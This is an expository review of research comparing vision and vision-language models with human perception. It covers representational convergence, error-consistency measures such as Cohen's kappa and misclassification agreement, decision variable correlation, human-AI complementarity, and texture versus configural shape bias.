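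The dispute continues. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the drop in CKA can come from calibrating a maximum over layers, which would leave overall convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that nearest-neighbour measures compare which items are neighbours, while CKA compares how similar items are, so the measures differ in more than whether they capture local or overall structure.

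Other evidence also suggests that image and text models share some structure. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes an experiment in which Schnaus and colleagues matched groups of images to category names using only the similarities among the images and among the names, with no examples of correct pairs. On a dataset with ten categories, the resulting classifier was right 51.1 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

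Ramidi and Scharp accept that a shared structure exists but doubt that it reveals reality itself, because all the training data come from people on Earth, who decide what to photograph and write about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds the philosophical objection that similar internal structures do not by themselves show that two models represent the same things in the world.

Models could converge on one another without converging on human concepts, so even settling whether models converge would tell us little about their similarity to people. The evidence for convergence is also strongest for near neighbours, whereas the largest differences from people on Levels are in the relations between broad categories. The direct evidence is less encouraging than the hypothesis, since agreement with people's choices barely rose with model accuracy or size in 2022 results, and the largest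 classifier tested on Levels had the lowest coarse score.

### Dimensions that many models share

*Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, a May 2026 study of 162 models, measured how widely models share the same dimensions. It paired each model's 50 dimensions one to one with those of every other model, choosing the pairing with the greatest total similarity. A dimension's universality score is its average similarity to its partners in the other 161 models, corrected for chance. A score of 0 means the dimension recurs no more than expected by chance, and 1 means every model has an exact copy.

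The most widely shared dimension scored 0.54, which is 64 percent of the practical maximum of about 0.84, the agreement between repeated runs on a single model. In the tenth of dimensions that recurred most across models, about 78 percent of the variation was between object categories. In the tenth that recurred least, about 71 percent was within categories, where photographs of the same kind of object differ in things like texture, colour and viewpoint.

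The researchers then looked for the cause by comparing models that differed in one respect.

| Factor | Models compared | Relation to universality |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 101 | Correlation of −0.04 |
| Number of parameters | 162 | Correlation of 0.08 |
| Architecture | 64 ImageNet classifiers | No significant effect |
| Amount of labelled data | 12, trained on ImageNet or a much larger version of it | No significant effect |
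| Captions | 9, trained with or without them | No significant effect |
| Visual task | 23 ResNet-50 networks | Clear effect |

They concluded that no single design choice explains why these dimensions recur. The results for accuracy and size are convincing because they rest on a hundred or more models. The results for captions and data are weaker, since a comparison of nine or twelve models could easily miss a real effect.

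The training objective does matter when tasks differ enough, as the last row shows. All 23 networks had the same architecture and training images. Those that learned to classify objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and the one that learned to remove noise from images had the least. In a separate comparison, very narrow training data had a similar effect. A network trained only on faces scored 0.056, compared with 0.102 to 0.106 for networks trained on varied objects.

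Models with more universal dimensions, meaning dimensions shared with other models, also predicted people's odd-one-out choices better (r = 0.76). Neither similarity to other models nor similarity to people followed from a model's size. The researchers suggest that both models and brains pick up real structure in the visual world. They also acknowledge that all their models were built for tasks people find useful and tested on photographs of everyday objects. Some of the similarity may therefore come from human choices about what to build and photograph, much as Ramidi and Scharp argue.

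### What multimodal models add

Models that handle both images and text might be closer to people than vision models are, because language contains a lot of information about how things are related. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested two of Google's multimodal models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on Levels. Both did about as well as the better vision models or slightly better, but scored well below vision models retrained on human-like judgments. The two Gemini models are well over a year old, and newer models may do better.

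A multimodal model can also answer questions about similarity directly, and its answers can differ from the distances between its representations because it can consider two images together before it responds. In a study summarised by Ramidi and Scharp, Du and colleagues collected odd-one-out judgments about the 1,854 THINGS objects from an earlier model, Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. A SPoSE embedding of these judgments had 66 interpretable dimensions, including "animal-related", and strongly resembled the embedding obtained from people's judgments.

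Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, studied a narrower domain in more depth: photographs of 360 rocks, 12 from each of 30 geological types. They asked several models to rate the similarity of all 64,620 pairs from 1 to 9. For CLIP and ResNet-50, which can't answer questions, they used the distances between representations. They turned each set of similarities into an eight-dimensional space, then rotated and stretched it to fit the dimensions people use, such as lightness and grain size.

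They also tested whether each space could predict how people classify rocks. In an earlier experiment, people had learned to sort 120 of them into ten types. The prediction assumes that people compare a new rock with the examples they remember, and that similarity falls with distance as exp(−c × distance), where c is a constant fitted to the data.

| Source of the space | Match on lightness | Match on red–green hue | Variation in people's classifications explained |
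|---|---|---|---|
| People's ratings | | | 83.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.93 | 0.32 | 89.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.93 | 0.41 | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.92 | 0.75 | 75.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.91 | 0.52 | 74.4% |
| CLIP | 0.86 | 0.09 | 72.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 55.0% |

Measured by correlation, most models captured lightness and shininess well but had trouble with hue. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the correlation on hue rose from 0.32 to 0.80 when the researchers allowed ten dimensions instead of eight. The hue information was probably spread over extra dimensions, although a larger space is also easier to rotate into a good fit.

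Two of the models' spaces predicted people's classifications better than the space built from people's own ratings. Sanders and colleagues attribute this to noise in the human data, where most pairs had only one or two ratings. The gap nearly vanished when the researchers added five more rated properties and let the importance of each dimension vary. GPT-4o's space then scored 92.8 percent, and the space from people's ratings scored 92.1 percent. All the images showed rocks, so the experiment tests fine distinctions within one domain, not the broad groupings where vision models differ most from people.

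It is also unclear how much the images contribute to a multimodal model's humanlike judgments. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* collected 35,000 similarity judgments from each of 77 open language models, using the names of 128 objects from THINGS. Models trained to follow instructions agreed with people more, but neither model size nor training on images as well as text made much difference. Since the models judged words and not photographs, the result mainly shows that text alone can provide much of the structure in human judgments.

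### When images and text disagree

A model that combines vision and language has to connect two similarity structures, which may not match. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) uses "representational misalignment" for this mismatch between image and text models. It differs from a mismatch with people, but it is relevant to whether adding language can bring a vision model closer to human concepts.

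In a collection of captioned photographs, image similarity and caption similarity differed by more than 0.4 in about 2 percent of cases. Two street scenes had almost the same image representation (a cosine similarity of 0.96), but their captions, one about red double-decker buses and the other about an old building with a spire, had a similarity of only 0.44. Two photographs of small birds on branches had nearly identical captions (0.97) but unrelated image representations (−0.06).

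Across the collection, the typical difference in cosine similarity between an image model and a text model was 3.3 times that between two text models. For two image models, the ratio was 1.3. However, both models in each same-type pair came from the same family. When Gideoni and colleagues compared image models from different families, DINOv3 and CLIP's image network, the ratio was 10.9. The measure therefore reflects how a model was trained at least as much as whether it processes images or text.

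The second test used analogies. In many text models, subtracting the representation of "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a point near "queen". The researchers collected pictures for 746 concepts and tried 15,455 such analogies.

Every text model had the right answer to an analogy among its ten nearest concepts more than 75 percent of the time, compared with less than 45 percent for every vision model. The vision models did worse partly because many of the analogies involve countries and capitals, and a photograph rarely shows which country a city belongs to.

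A linear map from one set of representations to another can exist only if every linear relation in the first set also holds in the second. If the image representation of "zebra" equals the sum of those for "horse" and "stripes", the same must be true of the word representations. Otherwise, a simple layer connecting the two sets can learn individual pairs of picture and word but can't reliably extend to new ones.

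Gideoni and colleagues trained models to connect vision and language while leaving certain concepts, such as pizza and umbrella, out of the paired examples. The vision network could already recognise these objects, and the language model had already learned the words. A version of LLaVA, an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, named the missing concepts in 21.5 percent of test images, compared with 87.3 percent when its training included them. Smaller models did so in less than 4 percent. The larger model's partial success suggests that some structure carries over to the missing concepts.

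They also trained 37 versions of LLaVA with different vision networks. Versions whose vision network shared more nearest neighbours with the language model did better on tests that such models often fail, such as counting the legs of a three-legged chicken. This overlap was almost unrelated to performance on two reasoning tests. The findings are correlational, and the researchers have not shown that reducing the mismatch would prevent the failures.

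Gideoni and colleagues expect the mismatch to persist at any scale, because pictures and words contain different information. The word "green" in a caption leaves out the exact shade, and no connecting layer can recover it. This is a strong argument against complete convergence, but it still allows considerable partial convergence. The vision models' scores on the analogies did rise slightly with size.

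## Comparing the mistakes of models and people image by image

People who use a vision model see only its answers, but the distances between its representations affect those answers. A readout divides the representation space into one region per category, and the representation of a blurred or unusual photograph can fall just over the border in a neighbouring region. The wrong label is then likely to name something that the model represents as similar to the correct category.

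The two invented models of dogs, lizards and ferns illustrate this. Both label all six images correctly. In Model A, the first lizard lies at 40° and the border with the dogs is at 25°. In Model B, it lies at 120° and the border with the ferns is at 105°. Suppose that blurring the photograph of this lizard moves its point 20° towards the nearest other category. The point then crosses the border in both models. They still have the same accuracy and fail on the same image, but Model A labels the lizard a dog and Model B labels it a fern.

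Two observers can be equally accurate and still fail on entirely different images. If, out of 100 photographs, one mislabels 20 taken from odd angles and the other mislabels 20 different ones with cluttered backgrounds, both score 80% but share no errors. To detect this, researchers have to compare the observers' answers image by image.

### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency. It starts from the share of images on which two observers are both right or both wrong. Some of this agreement is inevitable. Two observers who are each right 95 percent of the time agree on about 90.5 percent of images even if their errors are unrelated. The measure therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

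κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The formula is Cohen's kappa, which social scientists and doctors have long used to compare raters. A κ of 1 means two observers fail on exactly the same images, and 0 means they share no more failures than chance predicts. A negative value means they tend to fail on different images.

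Suppose a person and a model each label 100 images and get 80 right.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 70 | 10 |
| Person wrong | 10 | 10 |

They are both right on 70 images and both wrong on 10, so the observed agreement is 0.80. The expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which gives κ = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) found in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that, when two observers are equally accurate, κ is the share of results one would have to copy from the other to produce the same agreement. If the model copied the person's result, right or wrong, on 37.5 percent of the images and was right at random on 80 percent of the rest, the expected outcome would match the table above exactly.

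### How accuracy limits the score

Subtracting the expected agreement still leaves κ dependent on accuracy. Suppose that out of 100 images, the model is right on 95 and the person on 80. They make 5 and 20 errors, so on at least 15 images only one of them is right, and the observed agreement can't exceed 0.85. The expected agreement is 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.77, so κ is at most 0.08 / 0.23, or about 0.35. The model gets this score if the person is also wrong on all five images that the model gets wrong. Even then, it scores lower than the less accurate model in the first example.

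Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, derived a general limit for two accuracies that differ by d:

κ ≤ (1 − d)² / (1 + d²)

For a difference of 15 points, this gives 0.71, but two observers can reach that value only if their accuracies are 57.5 and 42.5 percent. The limit becomes much tighter as both accuracies approach 100 percent. If only one observer makes errors, κ is zero. If neither does, κ is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

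This is why most studies of errors use distorted or simplified images, on which both people and models fail fairly often. Klein and colleagues show that if people are right on exactly half of the images, κ equals the copied share whatever the model's accuracy. In practice, they recommend an accuracy of around 75 percent, never more than 90, and at least 1,000 images per observer.

### Which wrong label

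Error consistency counts every shared failure the same way. In *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024) object that a system can get the same score whether it mistakes bears for cats or for books. They propose two measures that take the wrong labels into account.

Misclassification agreement uses only the images that both observers get wrong. It has the same form as κ, but agreement means giving the same wrong label. The expected agreement depends on how often each observer uses each label on those images.

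Suppose the ten shared errors in the first example are all on photographs of lizards. The person calls five of the lizards snakes and five frogs. The model also calls five snakes and five frogs, and its label matches the person's on eight of the ten photographs. The observed agreement is 0.8, the expected agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the misclassification agreement is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. If another model called all ten lizards leaves, its misclassification agreement with the person would be zero, although its κ would still be 0.375. Only the first model's errors suggest that it places lizards near other animals.

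Class-level error divergence doesn't require the two observers to see the same images. For each true category, it compares how their wrong labels are distributed. If P and Q are the two distributions and M is their average, the difference for that category is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The divergence between two observers' error distributions is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no label in common. If one observer mislabels lizards as "snake" half the time and "frog" the other half, while another's errors are half "snake" and half "leaf", the divergence is 0.5. The final score is an average over categories that gives more weight to those with more errors.

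Researchers can therefore compare a new model with an old experiment that recorded only how often people mistook each category for each of the others. They can also compare the errors that different distortions cause. But the measure loses detail, since two observers could each mistake half of the lizards for frogs without agreeing on a single image.

In tests on distorted photographs, Xu and colleagues found many pairs of observers with high error consistency but low misclassification agreement, mostly on images so degraded that both observers had low accuracy. The reverse occurred mainly when both had high accuracy. Neither measure is safe to use alone at these extremes, because there are few shared errors to examine when accuracy is high, and many labels may be guesses when it is very low.

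### The 2020 results and their reanalysis

Geirhos and colleagues applied error consistency to 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. People saw each image for a fifth of a second, then chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. The images included ordinary photographs, line drawings, silhouettes and pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture.

The networks' error consistency with people was close to zero on the line drawings and the pictures with conflicting textures. The table gives some results for the conflicting textures.

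| Pair | κ |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S has recurrent connections, which feed signals back into the network, and its designers had presented it as the best current model of the brain's object-recognition pathway. Its errors were no more like people's than an ordinary network's were. The networks also agreed with one another more than people agreed with each other on all three kinds of altered image. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy made more humanlike errors on silhouettes, but not on line drawings or images with conflicting textures. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very likely use different strategies.

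Later studies extended the comparison to more models and distortions but often reported κ without any measure of uncertainty. Klein and colleagues reanalysed data from 2021 on 52 models and 17 kinds of altered image, using bootstrapping. This method draws images at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, recalculates κ, and repeats the process thousands of times to show how much κ depends on which images were in the test.

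The gap between people and models remained, but every model's confidence interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. The broad order was more stable. The original ranking and the resampled ones had an average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.88, so about 94 percent of model pairs kept their order. On Brain-Score, a public leaderboard of how closely models resemble the brain, a vision transformer trained with CLIP's method came first for error consistency, but any of the top ten could have been second.

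These wide intervals are not surprising. Even with 400 images, a 95 percent interval in Klein and colleagues' simulations spanned about 0.2, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines that the 2021 study reported.

Bootstrapping accounts for noise, but not for the limit that a difference in accuracy puts on κ. Two people usually have similar accuracies, while a person and a model often don't, so pairs of people can usually reach a higher κ. In the 2020 silhouette test, people were right 75 percent of the time and the networks 54 percent on average. A pair with these accuracies can't have a κ above 0.56, even if their errors overlap as much as possible. Part of the gap therefore comes from the networks making more errors, regardless of which images they got wrong.

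### Decision variable correlation

Qian and colleagues identified a second problem, in how the networks' outputs were converted into answers. The networks in the 2020 study had learned 1,000 ImageNet categories, but people chose among 16. To make the answers comparable, Geirhos and colleagues averaged the probabilities of the ImageNet categories within each of the 16 broader ones, which they considered the optimal method. Qian and colleagues found that this averaging made the networks strongly favour some answers over others on line drawings.

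A bias that two networks share raises their κ. For example, two networks that answer "clock" whenever an image is unclear will both be right on the unclear clocks and both wrong on every other unclear image, even if their representations have little in common. When Qian and colleagues replaced the averaging with a readout fitted to the 16 categories, networks no longer appeared exceptionally similar to one another.

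Their alternative, decision variable correlation, compares two representations along the directions that matter for a task:

1. Choose two categories, such as cars and planes.
2. In each observer's representation, find the direction that best separates them.
3. Record each image's position along that direction. This is the decision variable, which shows how strongly the observer's representation favours one category over the other.
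4. Correlate the two observers' positions for the images of each category, then average over all categories and pairs.

Moving the cut-off between "car" and "plane" changes some answers but not the images' positions, so a biased readout doesn't affect the result. The method also uses images that both observers classify correctly. A car that both only just classify as a car contributes as much as one that both get wrong.

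The researchers applied this to recordings from two macaques that had viewed 3,200 images of eight kinds of object. They took 100 neurons per animal from the visual areas V4 and IT, and corrected for noise by checking how well one half of an observer's neurons or units agreed with the other half.

| Pair | Number of networks | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two monkeys | | 0.57 |
| Monkey and a network trained on ImageNet | 43 | 0.29 |
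| Monkey and a network trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to images | 9 | 0.27 |
| Monkey and a network trained on larger datasets | 13 | 0.24 |

Among the 43 ImageNet networks, the more accurate ones resembled the monkeys less (r = −0.70). Larger training sets did not help either, although they had appeared to make models' errors more humanlike in the 2021 study. Qian and colleagues suggest that κ may have risen in that study because models trained on more data handled distorted images better, which brought their accuracy closer to people's.

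They also calculated κ on the monkey data, using fitted readouts for both brains and networks. It was 0.22 between the monkeys, 0.23 on average between networks, and 0.13 between a network and a monkey. With a better readout, networks therefore still differ from brains but, unlike in the 2020 finding, they are not far more consistent with one another than living observers are.

The evidence from monkeys is weak because it comes from only two animals, and chairs and planes may mean little to them. The method also requires access to each observer's representation, so researchers can't use it when they have only people's answers.

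### Distortions graded by human difficulty

Researchers who study errors also have to choose which distorted images to compare. They control blur by the width of a filter and contrast by a percentage, and these scales have no common unit. Averaging over all settings mixes images that almost everyone recognises with images that nobody can. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (March 2026), Xu, Dickens and colleagues put 14 types of distortion on one scale based on how much each setting lowers people's accuracy.

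The scale uses the logit of accuracy, ln[a / (1 − a)], which spreads out values close to 100 percent. The score for a distortion is

Δ = (mean logit with distortion − mean logit without) / standard deviation without

On undistorted images, people's mean logit was 2.14 (about 89 percent correct), with a standard deviation of 0.28. A distortion that reduces accuracy to 75 percent, a logit of 1.10, therefore scores about −3.7, or 3.7 standard deviations below the mean. By this measure, a blurred image and one that has lost coarse detail can be equally hard, even though they look very different.

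The researchers used a clustering method to divide the scores into four ranges, then compared people with 31 models: 13 convolutional networks, nine models they classed as vision transformers, and nine vision-language models. For each condition, they averaged a model's error consistency and misclassification agreement with people, then divided the result by the same average for pairs of people. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model's errors matched people's as well as people's errors matched one another.

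| Range | People's accuracy | Result by model family |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Close to normal | Not ranked |
| Near | Moderately reduced | Vision-language models and convolutional networks above transformers |
| Far | Strongly reduced | Vision-language models and transformers above convolutional networks |
| Extreme | No better than guessing | Left out |

The order in this table agrees with the paper's abstract and statistical tests, but the paper's introduction reverses convolutional networks and transformers. In the near range, transformers had the least humanlike errors even though they were often more accurate than the other families. In the far range, convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero under strong blur and noise.

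Xu and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks depend heavily on texture, and that people may also use it when an image is slightly unclear. Mild distortions leave texture partly intact, but strong blur removes fine texture. Transformers may handle strong blur better because they depend less on fine texture. The experiment did not test this explanation directly.

People's own errors also changed with difficulty. In the near range, people tended to fail on the same images and often chose the same wrong label, as if the distortion made the object resemble something else. In the far range, shared wrong labels became rare faster than shared failures did. By the class-level measure, two distortions of similar difficulty produced more similar errors than two settings of the same distortion. An average over all strengths of blur would therefore combine quite different patterns of error.

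Grading images by human difficulty only partly solves the problem with accuracy, because a model's accuracy can still differ greatly from people's. If people are right on 60 percent of the images in some condition and a network on 20 percent, κ can't exceed about 0.29. This limit may partly explain the convolutional networks' low scores in the far range. The families differ in training data as well as architecture, and the researchers counted EfficientNet, normally considered a convolutional network, among the transformers. Only four people judged each condition. The change in ranking is a good reason to analyse mild and severe distortions separately, but it doesn't show that architecture causes the difference.

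### Newer models

Some newer models make errors much more like people's. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models, including versions of GPT-5 and Claude, on 80 silhouettes and compared their answers with those of ten people. The people were right 71.9 percent of the time, and their average κ with one another was 0.489. The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | Accuracy | κ with people |
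|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 0.453 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7% | 0.389 |
| SigLIP | 83.8% | 0.365 |
| ViT-B classifier | 76.2% | 0.218 |

GPT-5.5 and the ViT-B classifier have the same accuracy, but GPT-5.5 has more than twice the error consistency with people. Of the 34 models that were more accurate than people, only the top four in the table reached the human level of consistency. The two Claude models show that a later version isn't always more humanlike.

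Eighty images are far fewer than the 1,000 that Klein and colleagues recommend, so the order of the leading models is uncertain. Agreement between pairs of people also varied widely, from 0.150 to 0.812. Still, the results make it hard to argue that all vision models make unhuman mistakes. But silhouettes were already the altered images most favourable to models in 2020, and other distortions may still produce a large gap between models and people. On the new distortions in *LAION-C* (2025), an earlier group of models had κ values with people between 0.15 and 0.45.

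### From mistakes back to representations

Errors can reveal something about a model only if they are not just random. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) ran six vision-language models three times on a task that involved following paths through an image. Agreement between runs of the same model (κ) ranged from 0.64 to 0.96. When two runs both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong answer in 42 to 74 percent of cases, although many wrong answers were possible. Most of these failures were therefore systematic.

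Xu and colleagues (2024) directly tested whether pairs of networks that make similar errors also have similar representations, as measured by CKA and other methods. Within a dataset, such pairs usually did. The correlations were weaker across datasets, and error consistency missed some differences. For example, a network called Inception had representations unlike those of other convolutional networks, which was visible in its misclassification agreement but much less so in its error consistency. The researchers had no internal data from people, so they could test the link only between machines.

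When the observers are a person and a model, the inference is weaker. Geirhos and colleagues describe consistent errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. They compare this to two sorting programs that use different algorithms but always produce the same list. A person and a model may both fail on a photograph because it is dark. Athreya and Malladi show that κ is a rescaled covariance between a model's success on each image and the share of people who get it right. A high κ therefore means that the model tends to fail on the same images as people, which can happen for different reasons.

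Two systems can have the same representations and still make different errors, because the readout can cause the difference, as the swapped weights in Model A did. A researcher who saw only the labels could not tell whether the readout or the representation had changed. To find out, researchers have to fit the same kind of readout to both systems or compare the representations themselves.

Labels also test only the borders between categories, and a label like "lizard" doesn't show which broad category a model places the image near. A model could make humanlike errors on individual objects and still group those objects differently from people.

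One result from Athreya and Malladi suggests that a model can make humanlike errors on one task without grouping images as people do on another. Claude Opus 4.6 had the most humanlike errors on silhouettes, but when asked for the odd one out among three THINGS photographs, it agreed with people only 40.4 percent of the time. Always choosing the same position would have scored 39 percent, and GPT-5.5 scored 56.2 percent. The models gave written answers about a numbered picture, so these scores don't measure distances between representations.

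### When different mistakes help

A model meant to explain human vision should make errors that resemble people's, but one meant to check people's work can be more useful if its errors differ, because the model and the person can each catch what the other misses. Suppose two observers are each right on 80 of 100 images. Together, they could at best be right on every image that at least one of them gets right.

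| κ between the two | Images both get wrong | Best possible joint score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 16 | 84 |
| 0.375 | 10 | 90 |
| 0 | 4 | 96 |

Reaching this score in practice requires knowing whom to trust on each image, and confidence can help with that. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, studied 13 classifiers that had learned from people's own imperfect labels for small photographs in ten categories. The classifiers were right on 84.5 to 90 percent of the test images, compared with about 82 percent for the people, but people were more accurate when a classifier had low confidence. The classifiers tended to make the same mistakes as one another, even when they had different architectures or learned from different people's labels, while people made different mistakes from the classifiers. A simple team of a person and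 a classifier did better than either alone and better than two classifiers together.

Combining human and machine judgments has limited benefit, because images that people found hard were usually hard for the classifiers too. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) presents a statistical model for combining these judgments that allows for differences in how people and machines express confidence. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* uses a simpler method that weights each team member's judgment by confidence. Adding a person to a team of machines improved the team's performance on noisy photographs.

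Comparing the answers of different models can also expose errors. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) tested whether models could click on the right place in an image. When GPT-6.1 made an error, a second run usually repeated it, so comparing the two runs exposed only 4 of 23 errors. Comparing GPT-6.1 with a different model exposed 14. The number of errors is small, but the result fits the finding that a single model's mistakes are systematic.

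A person may be a better check on a model than a second model is, even outside vision. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared people and models on judgments about AI safety, on which they were similarly accurate. The correlation between the errors of people and models was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between two models from different companies. Choosing the right answer whenever either member of a pair had it would have raised accuracy to 78 or 79 percent for a person and a model, but only to 75 percent for the two models.

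*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) worked out how a person's and a model's errors must be related for their combined judgement to beat either alone, and found that current models often don't meet these conditions on forecasting tasks. Prompts meant to make the models' errors less like people's had little effect.

Making a model agree with people also conflicts with making it good at correcting them. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) proves for a simplified case that one model can't be the best at both if people sometimes err and the two aims call for different models. A small gain in agreement can cause a much larger loss in the model's ability to correct mistakes. The paper therefore proposes combining separate models, one that agrees with people and one that makes up for their weaknesses.

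## Mistakes on images that separate texture from shape

When a model labels an ordinary photograph "cat", it is hard to tell whether it relied on the outline, the fur or the sofa underneath, since these often appear together. Researchers can separate such cues with images in which two cues point to different answers or only one cue is left. If an image has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, a model that answers "elephant" has relied on the skin.

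| Design | What the image contains | Answer that points to a local cue |
|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | A cat's outline filled with elephant skin | "Elephant" |
| Silhouette | A solid black outline with no inner detail | Any wrong label |
| Rearranged parts | A bear's parts in the wrong places | "Bear" |
| Fragmented contour | Short pieces of an object's outline | Any wrong label |

Some of these answers are stronger evidence than others of what a model relies on. In a cue-conflict image, the wrong label shows which cue the model followed. A wrong label for a silhouette is harder to interpret, because the model may have seen few solid black shapes in training. If a model still gives the original label after an object's parts are rearranged, it doesn't need the parts to be in the right places.

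### Findings from 2018 to 2022

Geirhos and colleagues introduced the cat with elephant skin in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). Their other images included a bear made of aluminium cans and an aeroplane filled with clock faces, according to Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019). People named the shape almost every time, while four networks tended to name the texture. The researchers proposed the "texture hypothesis", that convolutional networks rely more on texture than on overall shape to recognise objects. They noted that a network can label ImageNet photographs from small patches alone, so a model trained on ImageNet may not need to learn much about shape.

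*Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (Baker, Lu and colleagues, 2018) distinguished between an object's overall shape and the small contours along its edge. When the researchers scrambled the overall shape but kept the local contours, people's accuracy fell to 28 percent, but the networks gave the same labels as before. Changing the local contours while keeping the overall shape had the opposite effect. The networks therefore used some shape information, but only in small pieces, such as the curve of an ear.

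In 2022, Nicholas Baker and James Elder tested whether networks use the arrangement of an object's parts to recognise it. They cut silhouettes in half across the middle, flipped the bottom half and rejoined the two, making images that York University calls "Frankensteins". They concluded that networks, unlike people, do not recognise objects by the way their parts fit together. However, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) point out in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* that the flip does not change a symmetrical shape.

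### Why a ratio can mislead

Researchers usually summarise cue-conflict results as a shape bias:

shape bias = S / (S + T)

S is the share of images the model labels by shape, and T is the share it labels by texture. People score about 95 percent, while a standard ResNet-50 chooses the texture 70 to 80 percent of the time. The formula ignores images the model labels by neither, which can make a model look better at recognising shape than it is. Here is an invented example of a model before and after training that suppresses texture.

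| | Labelled by shape | Labelled by texture | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 60% | 20% | 25% |
| After | 20% | 20% | 60% | 50% |

The shape bias doubles, although the model recognises no more shapes than before. It has only become worse at recognising textures.

Doshi and colleagues found that this problem affects real networks. In the usual cue-conflict images, the misleading texture also covers the background. When the researchers removed it only from the background, shape bias rose across 86 networks, even on a version of the score that adjusts for accuracy on shapes. The rise was about as large as the rise from training on stylised images, which are photographs repainted in various artistic styles so that texture no longer predicts the label. In a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images, small textured fragments still often had the most influence on the label.

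The ratio also treats shape and texture as competing cues, although a good vision system, like a person, can use both. Doshi and colleagues therefore wanted a test of how well a model uses shape, regardless of how it uses texture.

### The configural shape score

One test uses visual anagrams, pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. For example, one set of pieces forms a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. Both pictures contain the same local textures, so a model can distinguish the animals only by how the pieces are arranged.

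The researchers made the pairs with an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. At each step, the generator calculated how to make the picture look more like the first animal, and how to make the rearranged picture look more like the second. A program moved the second set of changes back to the original positions and combined it with the first, so the same pieces gradually came to fit both animals.

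The final set had 72 pairs showing nine animals: bears, bunnies, cats, elephants, frogs, lizards, tigers, turtles and wolves. A model gets credit for a pair only if it labels both pictures correctly:

configural shape score = pairs with both pictures correct / all pairs

Guessing among nine possible answers gives a score of 1/9 × 1/9, or about 1.2 percent. A model that ignores the arrangement would give both pictures the same label, so it could label half of the pictures correctly and still have a configural shape score of zero. Suppressing texture can't raise this score either, because the model still has to recognise both animals.

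Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained models. The table shows five.

| Model | Training | ImageNet accuracy | Configural shape score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP (ViT-B/16) | Images with text | 74.96% | 77.78% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images only | 84.1% | 61.11% |
| ViT-B/16 | Image labels | 76.35% | 23.61% |
| BagNet-33 | Image labels | 61.28% | 5.5% |
| BagNet-9 | Image labels | 41.38% | 2.78% |

SigLIP and the ViT-B/16 classifier have the same basic architecture and similar ImageNet accuracy, but SigLIP got 56 of the 72 pairs right and the classifier only 17. An EVA-CLIP model, which also learned from images with text, matched SigLIP's score, while ResNet-50 got 12 right. The best models came close to people, who saw each picture for three quarters of a second and then chose one of nine icons.

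Training networks on stylised images raised their shape bias considerably but had little or no effect on their configural shape score. The same was true of training them to resist tiny, misleading changes to images, and of letting only the most active units in each layer pass on signals. Across all the models, the two scores correlated at 0.64, so they shared about 41 percent of their variance.

The configural shape score also predicted other abilities better than shape bias did. Its correlation with accuracy on noisy images was 0.81, compared with 0.62 for shape bias. Its correlation with how much a model relies on the object rather than the background was 0.76, compared with 0.32 for shape bias.

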